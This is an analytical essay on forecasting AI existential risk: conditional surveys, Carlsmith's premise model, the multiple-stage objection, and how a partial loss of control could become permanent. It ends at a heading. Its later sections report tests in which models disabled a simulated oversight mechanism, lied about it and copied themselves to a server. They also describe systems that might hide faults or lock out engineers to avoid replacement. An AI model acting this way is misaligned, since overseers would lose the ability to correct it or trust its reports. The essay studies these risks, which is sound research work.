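All the figures are medians, and the medians in one row can come from different people.

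The groups would learn from very different things. If at least three of five named alignment researchers halved their own forecasts, the concerned group's median would be 6%, while the median sceptic's forecast wouldn't change. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think people treated these changes of mind as evidence about the world in 2030, reasoning that if someone whose judgement they trusted had changed their mind, something must have happened to justify it.

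The election is the event most like administrative disempowerment, because AI systems would be taking political power from people. It would raise the sceptics' median forecast about tenfold. Yet most of the superforecasters in *Conditional Trees*, who seem to have come largely from this same debate, would barely change their forecasts after a lockout, even one that stopped 5% of a country's citizens from voting.

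The definitions probably explain much of this. The election question requires an AI system to act intentionally and without human direction, but a lockout ordered by a government would count as administrative disempowerment. The sceptics gave the election event a 0.3% chance, so it would greatly surprise them, whereas most of the superforecasters thought a lockout fairly likely. If the definitions are the reason, forecasters who dismiss a lockout under the broad definition might still react strongly to one that no human had ordered.

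The concerned group's median would hardly change after such an election. Behind it, five people would raise their forecasts and three would lower them.

### Tests that find dangerous capabilities

The question that would do most to bring the two groups together is whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will find that leading systems can plan how to copy themselves, can acquire resources, and can evade deactivation outside a controlled setting. After such a finding, Kim, a sceptic (all the names are aliases), would raise their forecast from 0.02% to 5%, reasoning that a single mistake or one malicious person could then release an AI that spreads like a virus.

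Nine of the eleven sceptics and eight of the eleven concerned participants would raise their forecasts. The other three concerned participants would lower theirs. One of them, Ume, would go from 60% to 3%. Ume thought a dangerous system clever enough to pass these tests would have little reason to reveal its abilities while it could still lose, so a system that showed them openly was probably well aligned. Another concerned participant took the finding as a sign that testing was working.

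The size of the typical change depends on the method of calculation. The table gives separate medians for the concerned group, 23% without the finding and 25% with it. An appendix instead describes a rise from 22.9% to 30.5%, which apparently comes from the person with the median change. For the sceptics, the first method gives a rise to 1% and the second a rise to 0.25%.

Even answering this question would leave most of the disagreement unresolved. The researchers illustrate this with Blake, a sceptic who forecast 0.2%, and Yael, who was concerned and forecast 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points.

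| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Catastrophe if evaluators find the capabilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Catastrophe if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

The researchers combine the two probabilities of the finding into one, about 22%. The expected gap is then:

0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2 ≈ 21.6 points

That is about one point less than today. On the researchers' logarithmic measure, answering the question removes about 5% of the disagreement. The gap shrinks only if the evaluators find nothing, because Yael would then become less worried. If they found the capabilities, Blake would barely react and the two would end up further apart.

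### Would a warning shot raise or lower the forecast?

The question about two disasters, which the researchers call "escalating warning shots", produced the strangest result. The first disaster must kill at least 10,000 people or do at least $1 billion of damage within three days. The second must follow within three years and kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $10 billion of damage.

In the ten-minute version, six of eight concerned participants would raise their forecasts and two would lower them, and the median after the disasters was 37%. In the one-hour version, three would raise them and four would lower them, and the median was 17%. One person now put the chance of catastrophe after such events at 90% and another put it at 6%. (The table that counts these changes seems to have errors elsewhere. It lists all seven concerned respondents as less worried after a war between major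 powers, although their median forecast would roughly double. The rows for warning shots do match the medians.)

The concerned group overlapped substantially with the experts in *Conditional Trees*, who would on average multiply their forecasts by 1.9 after administrative disempowerment. On the one-hour figures, then, much the same people would lower their forecasts after mass death or enormous damage but raise them after administrative disempowerment. This is odd, especially because the second disaster implies that the response to the first failed to prevent it.

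Will Aldred, a reader, asked the Forecasting Research Institute whether alarm at a lockout might reduce the risk overall. He accepted that a warning shot suggests a more dangerous world, but added that the most dangerous AI systems would probably be good at avoiding detection. If so, a visible incident is weaker evidence of danger than it first appears.

There is some support for Aldred's view among the participants. James, a sceptic, said an AI system doing something bad wasn't enough to raise his forecast, because he expected society to react like an immune system. Blake thought a limited warning shot could reduce the risk if it caused enough alarm, but would become more worried if real harm continued or got worse. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts during the project did so because attention to AI was growing, even though no disaster had occurred.

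The most convincing of the institute's three replies is that the samples were tiny. The split was four to three, so one more person changing sides would reverse the majority, and only five experts answered the question about disempowerment.

The institute's suggestion that a lockout would provoke a weaker reaction than deaths is also plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. A government might defend a lockout as its own policy, and people who still had their money and their vote might not care much. But if losing political power especially alarmed the concerned group, their median should have moved on the election question, and it hardly did. A single AI disaster, which can involve 10,000 deaths, would raise seven of the eight forecasts in the concerned group, so deaths don't reliably reassure them either.

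The institute also suggested that different wording might explain the contrast between the two studies. But wording cannot explain why the concerned group's answers reversed, since the basic criteria were the same in both versions. The researchers added clarifications to the longer version, though, including that a terrorist attack with a weapon that only advanced AI made possible would count. Someone who had been imagining a rogue AI system might then have found the event less ominous. Other possible reasons are the extra time to think, the slightly different set of respondents, and the political attention to AI that spring, which may have made a good response easier to imagine. In its reply, the institute mentions only the one-hour result. The ten-minute result does not contrast with the other study, because the concerned group would become more worried after both kinds of event.

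Part of the contrast may also come from comparing a median with a mean. A relative risk can't fall below 0 but can rise far above 1, so increases can raise the mean more than decreases can lower it. In an invented example, three people's forecasts go from 30% to 90%, from 20% to 6% and from 20% to 10%. Their relative risks are 3, 0.3 and 0.5, with a median of 0.5 and a mean of about 1.27.

(3 + 0.3 + 0.5) / 3 ≈ 1.27

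Going by the mean, the event looks like bad news, although two of the three people would become less worried. The 1.9 for administrative disempowerment is a mean of this kind, while the 17% for warning shots is a median.

The puzzle now looks smaller, mostly because neither result is solid enough to need a special explanation. To find out whether lockouts worry people more than deaths do, researchers would have to ask the same forecasters both questions, and ask separately about worlds where society responds well and worlds where it responds badly.

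### When the condition is a capable AI system

Forecasters can also be asked to assume that a very capable AI system arrives, whether or not it does harm. The institute asked about this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, from which it later recruited the sceptics. The tournament's superforecasters would raise their extinction forecast more than fourfold if advanced AI arrived by 2070. Their low forecasts therefore depend partly on doubt that such systems will exist by then. To be consistent, an individual whose forecast would quadruple must give advanced AI no more than a 25% chance of arriving by 2070.

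The participants in the later debate answered a similar question about "transformative growth", meaning that the world economy grows by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. Ten of the 22 would raise their forecasts of catastrophe, eight would lower them and four would leave them alone. Two concerned participants show how far apart the readings could be:

| | Probability of the growth | Catastrophe if it happens | If not |
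|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent | 35% | 60% | 13.9% |
| Stella | 52% | 1% | 19.8% |

Vincent took such growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous. Stella noticed that the question excluded anything produced by AI systems outside human control. On her reading, such growth meant that people had already learned to control very powerful systems, and a later catastrophe would happen only if those methods failed on the next generation of systems.

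This is a problem for using capability as a stand-in for danger. It also suggests that a forecast conditional on an early loss of control should be easier to interpret, because it at least rules out Stella's reading.

### From catastrophe to extinction

Another indirect approach compares forecasts of extinction with forecasts of smaller catastrophes. In the tournament, a catastrophe meant that at least a tenth of humanity died within five years. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the median expert on AI gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that one catastrophe in four would end in extinction. Participants in the later debate gave forecasts for a much larger disaster, in which AI causes the death of more than 60% of humanity within five years.

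| Group | Smaller catastrophe | Extinction, or existential catastrophe | Implied chance of the second given the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament: experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Tournament: superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| Debate: concerned | 32% | 20% | 63% |
| Debate: sceptics | 1% | 0.12% | 12% |

In the tournament, the two groups' forecasts of extinction differ about eightfold, but they imply fairly similar chances that a catastrophe would end in extinction. The groups disagree mainly about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. In the debate, participants also disagree greatly about what would happen next.

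A ratio of medians may not match any individual's conditional forecast. Suppose three people put the chance of a catastrophe at 2%, 10% and 40%, and the chance of extinction at 2%, 1% and 4%. The medians are 10% and 2%, which gives a ratio of 20%, but the first person thinks every catastrophe would end in extinction and the other two think one in ten would. The calculation also assumes that any extinction would involve the smaller catastrophe, but a slow extinction might never kill 60% of people within any five-year period.

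A few participants did reveal their own ratios on the forum and in calls. Blake gave 1.5% for the death of 60% of humanity and 0.1% for existential catastrophe, a ratio of about 7%. Hank thought the death of 60% was four to five times as likely as extinction, which implies 20–25%. Dean, also a sceptic, gave 2.1% and 1.5%, which implies about 70%, so not all sceptics about AI risk believe that killing the last survivors would be the difficult part. Pascal, from the concerned group, remembered a difference of only about 20%, which implies more than 80%.

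Participants in the debate also forecast something close to a complete loss of control. They named the year by which they expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future, and to have at least as much power over humans as humans have over other species. The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics.

A person who held the concerned group's median views would think displacement by 2045 is at least 50% likely and existential catastrophe by 2100 is 20% likely. Even if every catastrophe happened in a world where AI had displaced humans by 2045, the chance of catastrophe in those worlds would be at most 0.20 / 0.50, or 40%. This person would therefore think humanity would probably survive the century, even after losing its dominant position. Some participants didn't think displacement was necessarily bad, so the 40% limit is less informative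 about a hostile takeover.

### When one question covers several outcomes

Many of the best-known figures come from surveys that combine extinction with disempowerment. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers two versions of such a question. The median probability of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 5% when the question covered AI advances of any kind, and 10% when it asked specifically about that outcome being caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI systems. The group's 2022 survey produced the same pattern.

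The median for loss of control should not be the higher one, because every disaster that results from losing control of AI is also a disaster that results from AI. It's possible that no respondent contradicted themselves, since not everyone answered both versions. Mentioning loss of control may also have made the outcome seem more likely by bringing a particular story to mind. The two medians can't be used to work out what share of the danger comes from loss of control, because dividing the loss-of-control median by the broader one gives 200%.

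A 2026 survey of AI safety leaders that included disempowerment in its question produced a mean of 34.1% and a median of 25%. Respondents understood "disempowerment" in different ways. One person might count a world that has slowly come to depend on AI systems and can no longer manage without them, while another might count only a violent seizure of power. These two people could both answer 25% but expect very different numbers of people to be alive in 2100.

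Rosenberg and colleagues show how much a combined question can hide, because they asked about the outcomes separately as well as together.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction intentionally | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| More than half the population is lost, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
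| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because of AI itself | 1% | 2.5% |
| Any of these | 35% | 7.6% |

The groups differ by a factor of less than five on the combined question, but by a factor of about 800 on intentional extinction by AI. The sceptics' medians for the three kinds of extinction add up to 0.06%, less than a hundredth of their 7.6% for the combined question. Most of the remaining probability is for a future in which people are alive and miserable, which the sceptics consider more likely than the concerned group does.

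## Models that multiply the probability of each stage

In the surveys so far, respondents estimate the chance of a distant outcome in one or two steps. Another method breaks the path to that outcome into stages. The forecaster estimates the probability of the first stage, then of each later stage assuming the earlier ones have happened, and multiplies the results. For example, if a flood has a 20% chance of reaching a town's levee, and the levee has a 30% chance of failing if it does, the town has a 6% chance of flooding. Because the later estimates are conditional, a reader can also assume that the early stages have happened and multiply only the remaining probabilities.

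### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith published the best-known model of this kind, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, in 2021, while he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or military strategy. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could do with power over people. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware.

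| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if all earlier premises are true |
|---|---|
| 1. People can build APS systems at an affordable cost | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| 4. Some of these systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage in total | 65% |
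| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

The result is a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by this route by 2070.

The third premise is that it will be much harder to build a system that behaves well in every situation it actually encounters after release than to build one that doesn't but still looks good enough for somebody to release. Carlsmith expects a perfectly aligned system to be very hard to build, but he gives the premise only 40%, partly because ordinary testing should expose many problems and partly because companies have reasons not to release systems they are unsure about.

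The fourth premise sets a threshold of a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith expects smaller accidents to give some warning first, and companies and governments would badly want to avoid a failure that large. But many developers, some of them careless, could cause one, and he is pessimistic about international coordination. On the fifth premise, he thinks damage on this scale is still far short of humanity losing everything, although a world where the first four premises have come true has already handled the problem badly.

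In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%, without publishing new figures for the premises. He may have raised the fifth premise, which he had told a critic he was thinking of revising. If nothing else changed, its probability would have to rise from 40% to about 78% for the total to reach 10%. He never put much weight on the exact result. His original estimate varied between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood, and pessimistic figures for every premise gave about 40%.

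### Where the superforecasters disagree

Open Philanthropy later funded a $231,000 contract with the forecasting company Good Judgment to have superforecasters review the report. The superforecasters first worked alone, then challenged one another on a shared platform, and made their last changes in May 2023. The figures below are the group's medians. The "so far" columns show the product of the probabilities of all the premises up to that point.

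| Premise | Carlsmith | So far | Superforecasters | So far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are possible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| 5. Permanent disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

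The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises and more optimistic about the fourth. These differences roughly cancel out, so the two forecasts are close through the fourth premise. They differ by a factor of eight on the fifth. Carlsmith gives a 40% chance that a trillion dollars of damage would grow into permanent disempowerment, and the superforecasters give 5%. Among the report's other reviewers, the philosopher David Thorstad gave this premise 0.5%, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, gave it 95%.

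The model also gives a forecast conditional on a serious loss of control. If the first four premises have come true, only the last two remain:

Carlsmith: 0.40 × 0.95 = 38%

Superforecasters: 0.05 × 0.40 = 2%

Dividing the conditional probabilities by the overall ones gives relative risks of about 7 for Carlsmith and 10 for the superforecasters. The superforecasters are much less worried than Carlsmith, but their relative risk is higher because they thought the world was less likely to reach that point.

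Both values are far above the 1.9 that the experts in *Conditional Trees* gave for administrative disempowerment. This is partly because every catastrophe in the model has to pass through every stage, so the relative risk of reaching a stage is always as high as consistency allows. A lockout from bank accounts isn't a stage in Carlsmith's argument. Catastrophe could come without one, and a lockout could happen without any AI system seeking power. The 38% and the 2% therefore apply to a much more alarming event than a lockout.

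The first two premises look more likely now than they did in 2021, since companies are competing to build AI systems that plan and act on their own. If both were certain, Carlsmith's figures would give about 10% and the superforecasters' about 0.3%. Faster progress than either expected therefore does little to settle their disagreement, unless it also changes the probabilities of the later premises. It might change them, because people would have less time to learn how to align such systems.

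### Disempowerment, value and extinction

The sixth premise is partly a question of value, since two people could imagine the same future and disagree about whether it is an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith gives the premise 95%, though he says he hasn't thought about it much. He mentions some grounds for optimism about a future in which people have lost power, such as the possibility that the AI systems share some human aims or have good lives of their own. The superforecasters' 40% could reflect a different moral view, a different picture of how the AI systems would behave, or both. Carlsmith was particularly reluctant to defer to them here because he regarded the question as largely philosophical.

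None of the six premises covers how many people survive, so the 5% is not a probability of extinction. To get one, a forecaster would have to replace the last premise with the chance that disempowerment leads to everyone's death. With Carlsmith's first five premises, a 10% chance would put the probability of extinction by 2070 at about 0.5%, and a 50% chance would put it at about 2.7%.

Multiplying the probabilities of the first five premises gives an upper limit on the probability of extinction by this route, because killing everyone would also disempower everyone. The limit is 5.4% on Carlsmith's original figures and about 0.5% on the superforecasters' medians. It doesn't cover other routes, such as deliberate misuse.

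### One group, two answers

The superforecasters' median probabilities for the six premises multiply to 0.2%. When they estimated the chance that all six were true, their median was 1%, about five times as high.

This needn't mean that anyone contradicted themselves, because multiplying medians can mislead just as dividing them can. In an invented example with only two premises, three people answer as follows:

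| | First premise | Second premise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5% | 80% | 4% |
| Ben | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Cleo | 80% | 5% | 4% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 4% |

Everyone has multiplied correctly. But the two medians multiply to 1%, and the median of the three overall answers is 4%.

Individual superforecasters may also have given higher answers to the overall question than their own figures for the stages implied. If so, either their stage figures were too low or their overall answers were too high. The group's medians can't show which, but the conditional forecast depends on it. Multiplying the probabilities of the last two premises gives a 2% chance of catastrophe after a trillion dollars of damage. If the overall answer of 1% is right, and the chance of reaching that stage is still about 10%, the chance of catastrophe after that much damage is closer to 10%.

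The same people also answered a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They gave it a 40% chance of arriving by 2070 and, if it did, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Together these imply at least a 2.4% chance of such a catastrophe by 2200. The longer period could explain why this is higher than 1%. The definitions of AGI and APS systems differ, but Carlsmith doubted that they differ enough to justify so large a gap between the 40% for AGI and the 80% the same people gave for APS systems.

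### The multiple-stage objection

Some critics think that this method produces low numbers almost regardless of the subject. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, named the problem the multiple-stage fallacy. Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this criticism of Carlsmith in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*. People who want to sound reasonably uncertain tend to give each stage a probability fairly close to 50%. Multiplying six probabilities of 50% gives about 1.6%, while multiplying three gives 12.5%. Carlsmith's 5% falls between the two, and Soares worries that it mostly reflects the number of stages.

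He also thinks that when people estimate the probability of a later stage, they don't fully assume that the earlier stages have happened. If the first few stages happen despite seeming unlikely, they probably share a cause that also makes the later stages much more likely. He finds this mistake in an article by the statistician Nate Silver, who split Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into stages and multiplied their probabilities. If Trump was a very good campaigner, each stage he survived should have raised the estimate of his chances at the next.

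An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careful or careless, and a disaster needs six stages. Each stage has an 80% chance of happening in a careless world and a 20% chance in a careful one. Someone who doesn't know which world they live in should give the first stage 50%. If it happens, the world is probably careless, so they should give the second stage 68%. If each stage in turn happens, they should give the remaining four about 76%, 79%, 80% and 80%. Multiplying all six gives 13%. Someone who gives every stage 50% gets 1.6%, about an eighth of the right answer.

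Soares's figures for a three-stage version of Carlsmith's argument are 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. When he quickly put numbers on all six stages, he got about 69%. He took the difference as a sign that he makes the same mistake himself.

Carlsmith anticipated part of this. His report includes a version of the argument with three premises. He assigns them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. This is a weak test, because he already knew the first result and was deliberately keeping his answers consistent. He also rewrote the argument to estimate the chance of avoiding catastrophe, which came to 95%.

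Soares replies that the positive version doesn't fix the problem, because humanity is still safe if any one of the stages fails. He suggests a model in which survival requires three things: at least 20 years to prepare, an alignment problem that turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers who are competent and take it seriously. Someone who gave these probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would put the chance of survival at 22.5%. Carlsmith objects that survival doesn't strictly require all three, since people might solve an easy alignment problem in less than 20 years. His objection is fair, but a similar one applies to his own model, since catastrophe doesn't strictly require all six premises. Multiplying stages tends to underestimate the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster has divided into stages.

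Carlsmith accepts that common causes matter, but argues that some claims do have many separate parts. His example is the prediction that someone will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark is eating them. A forecaster should multiply the probabilities of those parts. In other cases, the forecaster should look for causes shared by several stages and make each a separate premise. He suggests sudden jumps in AI ability and general incompetence in society as possible shared causes. However, he sees little reason why the difficulty of alignment should depend on when APS systems arrive.

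The fourth and fifth premises probably share the most causes, because both depend on how well people deal with early failures. The superforecasters' answers to these two premises also lower their total the most. A habit of answering near 50% can't explain their 5% for the fifth premise. If that figure is too low, it is more likely because they pictured a trillion dollars of damage in a world that was otherwise coping well, when the earlier premises describe a world that has already released dangerous systems and failed to stop them.

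Eli Lifland, a forecaster who also reviewed the report, makes a related criticism. He thinks that asking how likely a catastrophe is focuses attention on one AI system or group of systems, when safety depends on every developer. He suggests asking instead how the world could reach a state where nobody releases a system that could disempower humanity. In an invented example, if each of 20 developers independently had a 5% chance of releasing such a system, the chance that at least one did would be 64%. High probabilities might therefore be justified, although people hesitate to give them because they sound overconfident.

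Lifland's answers for the six premises multiply to 30%. He put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI at 35–40%, which includes routes the premises leave out. Carlsmith replied that forecasting whether humanity reaches a good future would require him to cover many other problems, including the misuse of well-behaved AI systems. But he agreed that he could say more in his report about the need for a state in which no developer releases dangerous systems.

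Carlsmith says that his 5% is a lower limit because it leaves out some routes. For example, researchers might build APS systems without strong incentives, perhaps out of curiosity, or a simpler system might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. In his replies to Soares, he doubts that they account for close to half the total risk from power-seeking AI.

In their survey, the superforecasters read a description of the multiple-stage objection and then had to say whether the product of their answers differed much from the probability they would have given directly, and in which direction. Unlike the group's medians, this question can reveal an inconsistency within one person's answers, but it doesn't show which of the two probabilities is better. Reading about the objection first may also have led some people to look for a difference.

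Nine of the other reviewers gave a probability for every premise. For eight of them, the overall answer is close to the product of those probabilities, probably because they got it by multiplying. The ninth, Kokotajlo, had raised the multiple-stage problem himself. His six answers multiply to 44%, but his overall answer was 65%.

### Multiplying distributions instead of single numbers

Carlsmith was unsure about every one of his probabilities, but the multiplication uses only one value for each. Froolow, a health economist, tries to include that uncertainty in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022). For the essay, 42 people, mostly from online communities interested in AI risk, answered a modified set of Carlsmith's questions. They supposed that AGI had been invented, had no 2070 deadline, and answered an added question that separated out catastrophes in which someone deliberately gives the AI a harmful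 task. The average answers to the six questions multiply to 18.7%:

0.972 × 0.728 × 0.625 × 0.851 × 0.570 × 0.872 ≈ 0.187

Froolow then built 5,000 artificial forecasts. Each one multiplies six answers, one for each question, picked at random from everyone's answers to that question. The method comes from a study of the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why humans have found no sign of alien civilisations when some calculations suggest there should be many.

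About half of the artificial forecasts were below 3%, and around 5% were 50% or more. Froolow's best estimate is 1.6%. Low results are common because a high answer can't offset a low one. Four answers of 60% and one of 10% multiply to about 1.3%, and a sixth answer of 100% doesn't raise the result.

The main objection is that 1.6% is the wrong kind of average. If a coin toss decides whether humanity faces a 1% or a 50% risk, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 25.5%, and anyone betting should use that figure. Froolow instead uses the geometric mean of the odds. Here the odds are 1 to 99 and 1 to 1, and the square root of their product is about 1 to 10, or a probability of 9%.

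The ordinary average of Froolow's 5,000 artificial forecasts is about 9.7%. When the answers are drawn independently, multiplying the ordinary averages for each question should give a similar figure. The artificial forecasts therefore weren't needed to find it, and uncertainty about each stage doesn't by itself make catastrophe less likely.

Froolow has a partial defence, because the geometric mean of odds is a respectable way to combine different people's forecasts, and the essay's main argument is that the spread of possible risks matters more than any average. In a discussion with readers, Froolow compares this to buying a house in an area where some homes have dangerous wiring. The average house might have a 10% chance of catching fire each year, but a buyer would want to know whether a particular house has a 1% chance or a 50% chance. This would be good advice if the survey measured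 how risk varies between possible worlds, but it measures how opinions vary between people, and 42 people could disagree widely about a danger that is the same in every world.

Froolow admits another weakness: the method assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated. People who are pessimistic about one stage are often pessimistic about the next, and mixing their answers at random removes that link. This seems to matter less than the choice of average. When Froolow multiplied each person's own six answers and combined the results using the same kind of average as before, the estimate rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. A few very low answers matter more, since removing the most extreme tenth of the answers to each question, as a reader suggested, raised the estimate to about 7%.

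The survey also provides some evidence for the multiple-stage objection. Participants also estimated the overall risk directly, and their average was 23.2%, ten times the 2.3% from multiplying each person's answers for each stage. Very low answers pull down the 2.3% figure, so the gap exaggerates how inconsistent a typical participant was. But almost every participant's direct estimate was above 1.6%, so 1.6% is a poor summary of what the group believed.

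## How a partial loss of control could become complete

Carlsmith and the superforecasters disagreed most about whether a trillion dollars of damage by AI systems would grow into permanent disempowerment. A similar question applies to smaller losses of control. Courts, engineers and voters would normally reverse the damage if AI systems froze a million people's savings. The freeze could lead to a permanent loss of control only if something kept stopping them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* bases its framework on this difference between control that is extremely costly to regain and control that nobody can regain.

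Permanence is a demanding condition. In an invented example, people have a 10% chance each year of regaining control, however long ago they lost it. A loss of control that began in 2030 would have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting until 2100, because 0.9 multiplied by itself 70 times is about 0.0006. Now suppose the chance is 50% in the first year but halves every year after that. The outlook is much better at the start, yet there is a 29% chance that people never regain control:

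0.5 × 0.75 × 0.875 × 0.9375 × … ≈ 0.29

A loss of control that people can reverse at first becomes permanent only if their chance of reversing it shrinks towards zero. Researchers have suggested several reasons why it might. Nobody has observed a society go through the whole process, so the evidence consists of arguments and studies of a few of the steps.

### Why control could become harder to regain

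A partial loss of control could become complete if people depend on AI systems for work they can no longer do themselves. For example, a city might use an AI system to check applications for building permits, let its human inspectors retire, and train no new ones. If the system starts refusing permits for no good reason ten years later, the city can switch it off, but nobody is left who can do the checks. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, add that the shortage of skilled people could begin before the AI system arrives, because people have little reason to learn a skill they expect machines to take over.

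Researchers have observed early signs that reliance on AI could make it hard for institutions to take functions back. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a study of clinicians whose ability to detect tumours without AI had fallen by 6% after three months of using it. In a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But the clinicians could still do the job, and practice might well restore the lost skill. An institution permanently unable to take back a function is still hypothetical.

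A second reason is that a lockout can take away the means of ending it. People usually deal with a failing institution by voting, suing, striking or complaining in public. Someone who can't use their bank account will struggle to pay a lawyer, and someone cut off from the internet will struggle to find other victims. But this mechanism seems weak at the scale forecasters considered in *Conditional Trees*. If AI systems stop 5% of citizens from voting, the other 95% can still vote for a government to fix the problem. To prevent that, the lockout would have to be much larger or affect the people best placed to respond, such as judges, journalists and the engineers who maintain the system.

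Competition could also prevent a return to human decisions. Suppose a bank brings back human loan officers after a scandal. Its decisions become slower and more expensive, and customers move to rivals that still use AI. Kulveit and colleagues expect this pressure to affect companies throughout the economy and governments, since a country that relies on people for its defence might fall behind one that doesn't. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests that the pressure would start earlier, with people who work alongside AI assistants. A loan officer who accepts nearly everything an assistant recommends might outperform one who works alone, even if the loans no longer reflect the officer's own judgement.

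So far the evidence mostly concerns how quickly people adopt AI. By the middle of 2025, 46% of American workers used general-purpose AI, up from 30% the previous December, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. This growth doesn't show that an employer who stopped using AI would go out of business. A government could also remove the disadvantage of not using AI within its own country, for example by requiring every bank to employ human loan officers. Getting rival countries to agree to such a rule would be harder, especially for their armies.

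Stix and colleagues think these pressures will probably lead to a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough access, permissions and ability to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. The trigger could be a misaligned system or an ordinary malfunction. They consider it highly unlikely that society would never face such a threat, but they don't give a probability.

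### AI systems that resist correction

Repair would be harder still if the AI system worked against it. A system that runs a telephone network and has a goal of its own could no longer pursue that goal if engineers replaced it, so it would have a reason to hide its faults, copy itself elsewhere or lock the engineers out. Even a harmless goal could give it such a reason. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) quotes one researcher's example of a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee: "You can't fetch the coffee when you're dead". Some mathematical models support the idea that most goals would lead a sufficiently capable system to avoid human control, but the report warns against inferring too much from them.

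The 2026 edition lists three conditions for a severe loss of control. AI systems must be able to undermine human control, they must be inclined to do so, and people must have deployed them where they have the opportunity. The opportunity depends on how important the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. A lockout from bank accounts would be good evidence that people had given AI systems such opportunities. It would be weaker evidence of the ability or inclination, because a simple fault in a bank's software could also freeze accounts.

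Evidence on AI models' abilities and inclinations comes mainly from tests. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. In another experiment from the same study, a model was led to treat some code as its own and copied it to a new server. But the report, published in February 2026, judged that AI agents could not work independently for long enough to cause a loss of control, or reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computers. The first obstacle has since shrunk, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

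Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of this evidence by rating 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. They concluded that loss of control through power-seeking AI is "weakly plausible", a phrase that describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. They found several independent demonstrations of deception, but in artificial settings. The two available studies of whether AI systems can replicate themselves had conflicting results. No study scored highly on whether its results would apply outside the laboratory. The paper notes that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous abilities, since a fully realistic test could itself cause a disaster.

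Uuk and colleagues found that the evidence tilted slightly against AI systems having situational awareness, which includes knowing when someone is testing them. This looks surprising because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that models now regularly identify tests. The difference is partly because Uuk and colleagues covered systems released up to mid-2025. They also note that a model may answer questions about itself correctly because it has memorised text about AI models. The behaviour that matters most here is acting differently during a test, which doesn't depend on whether those correct answers come from awareness or memorisation.

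Even good evidence for each ability would not show that AI systems could combine these abilities to take and keep control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* likewise describes the existing evidence as evidence about component abilities. The January 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* described the routes to catastrophe only in general terms. The 2026 edition is clearer about the conditions, but it still lists a lack of detailed threat modelling among the main gaps in the evidence. It also concentrates on AI systems that actively undermine control and gives much less space to institutions that gradually hand control over.

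Other researchers have described the gradual route in more detail. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) presents it as a flowchart in which AI comes into wide use and displaces workers until people can't afford what they need to survive. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a different sequence, in which people transfer important authority to AI systems, their influence declines, they lose any realistic way of restoring it, and the loss becomes permanent. Both accounts make the steps easier to examine, but putting them in order does not show that each would lead to the next.

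### The argument for gradual disempowerment

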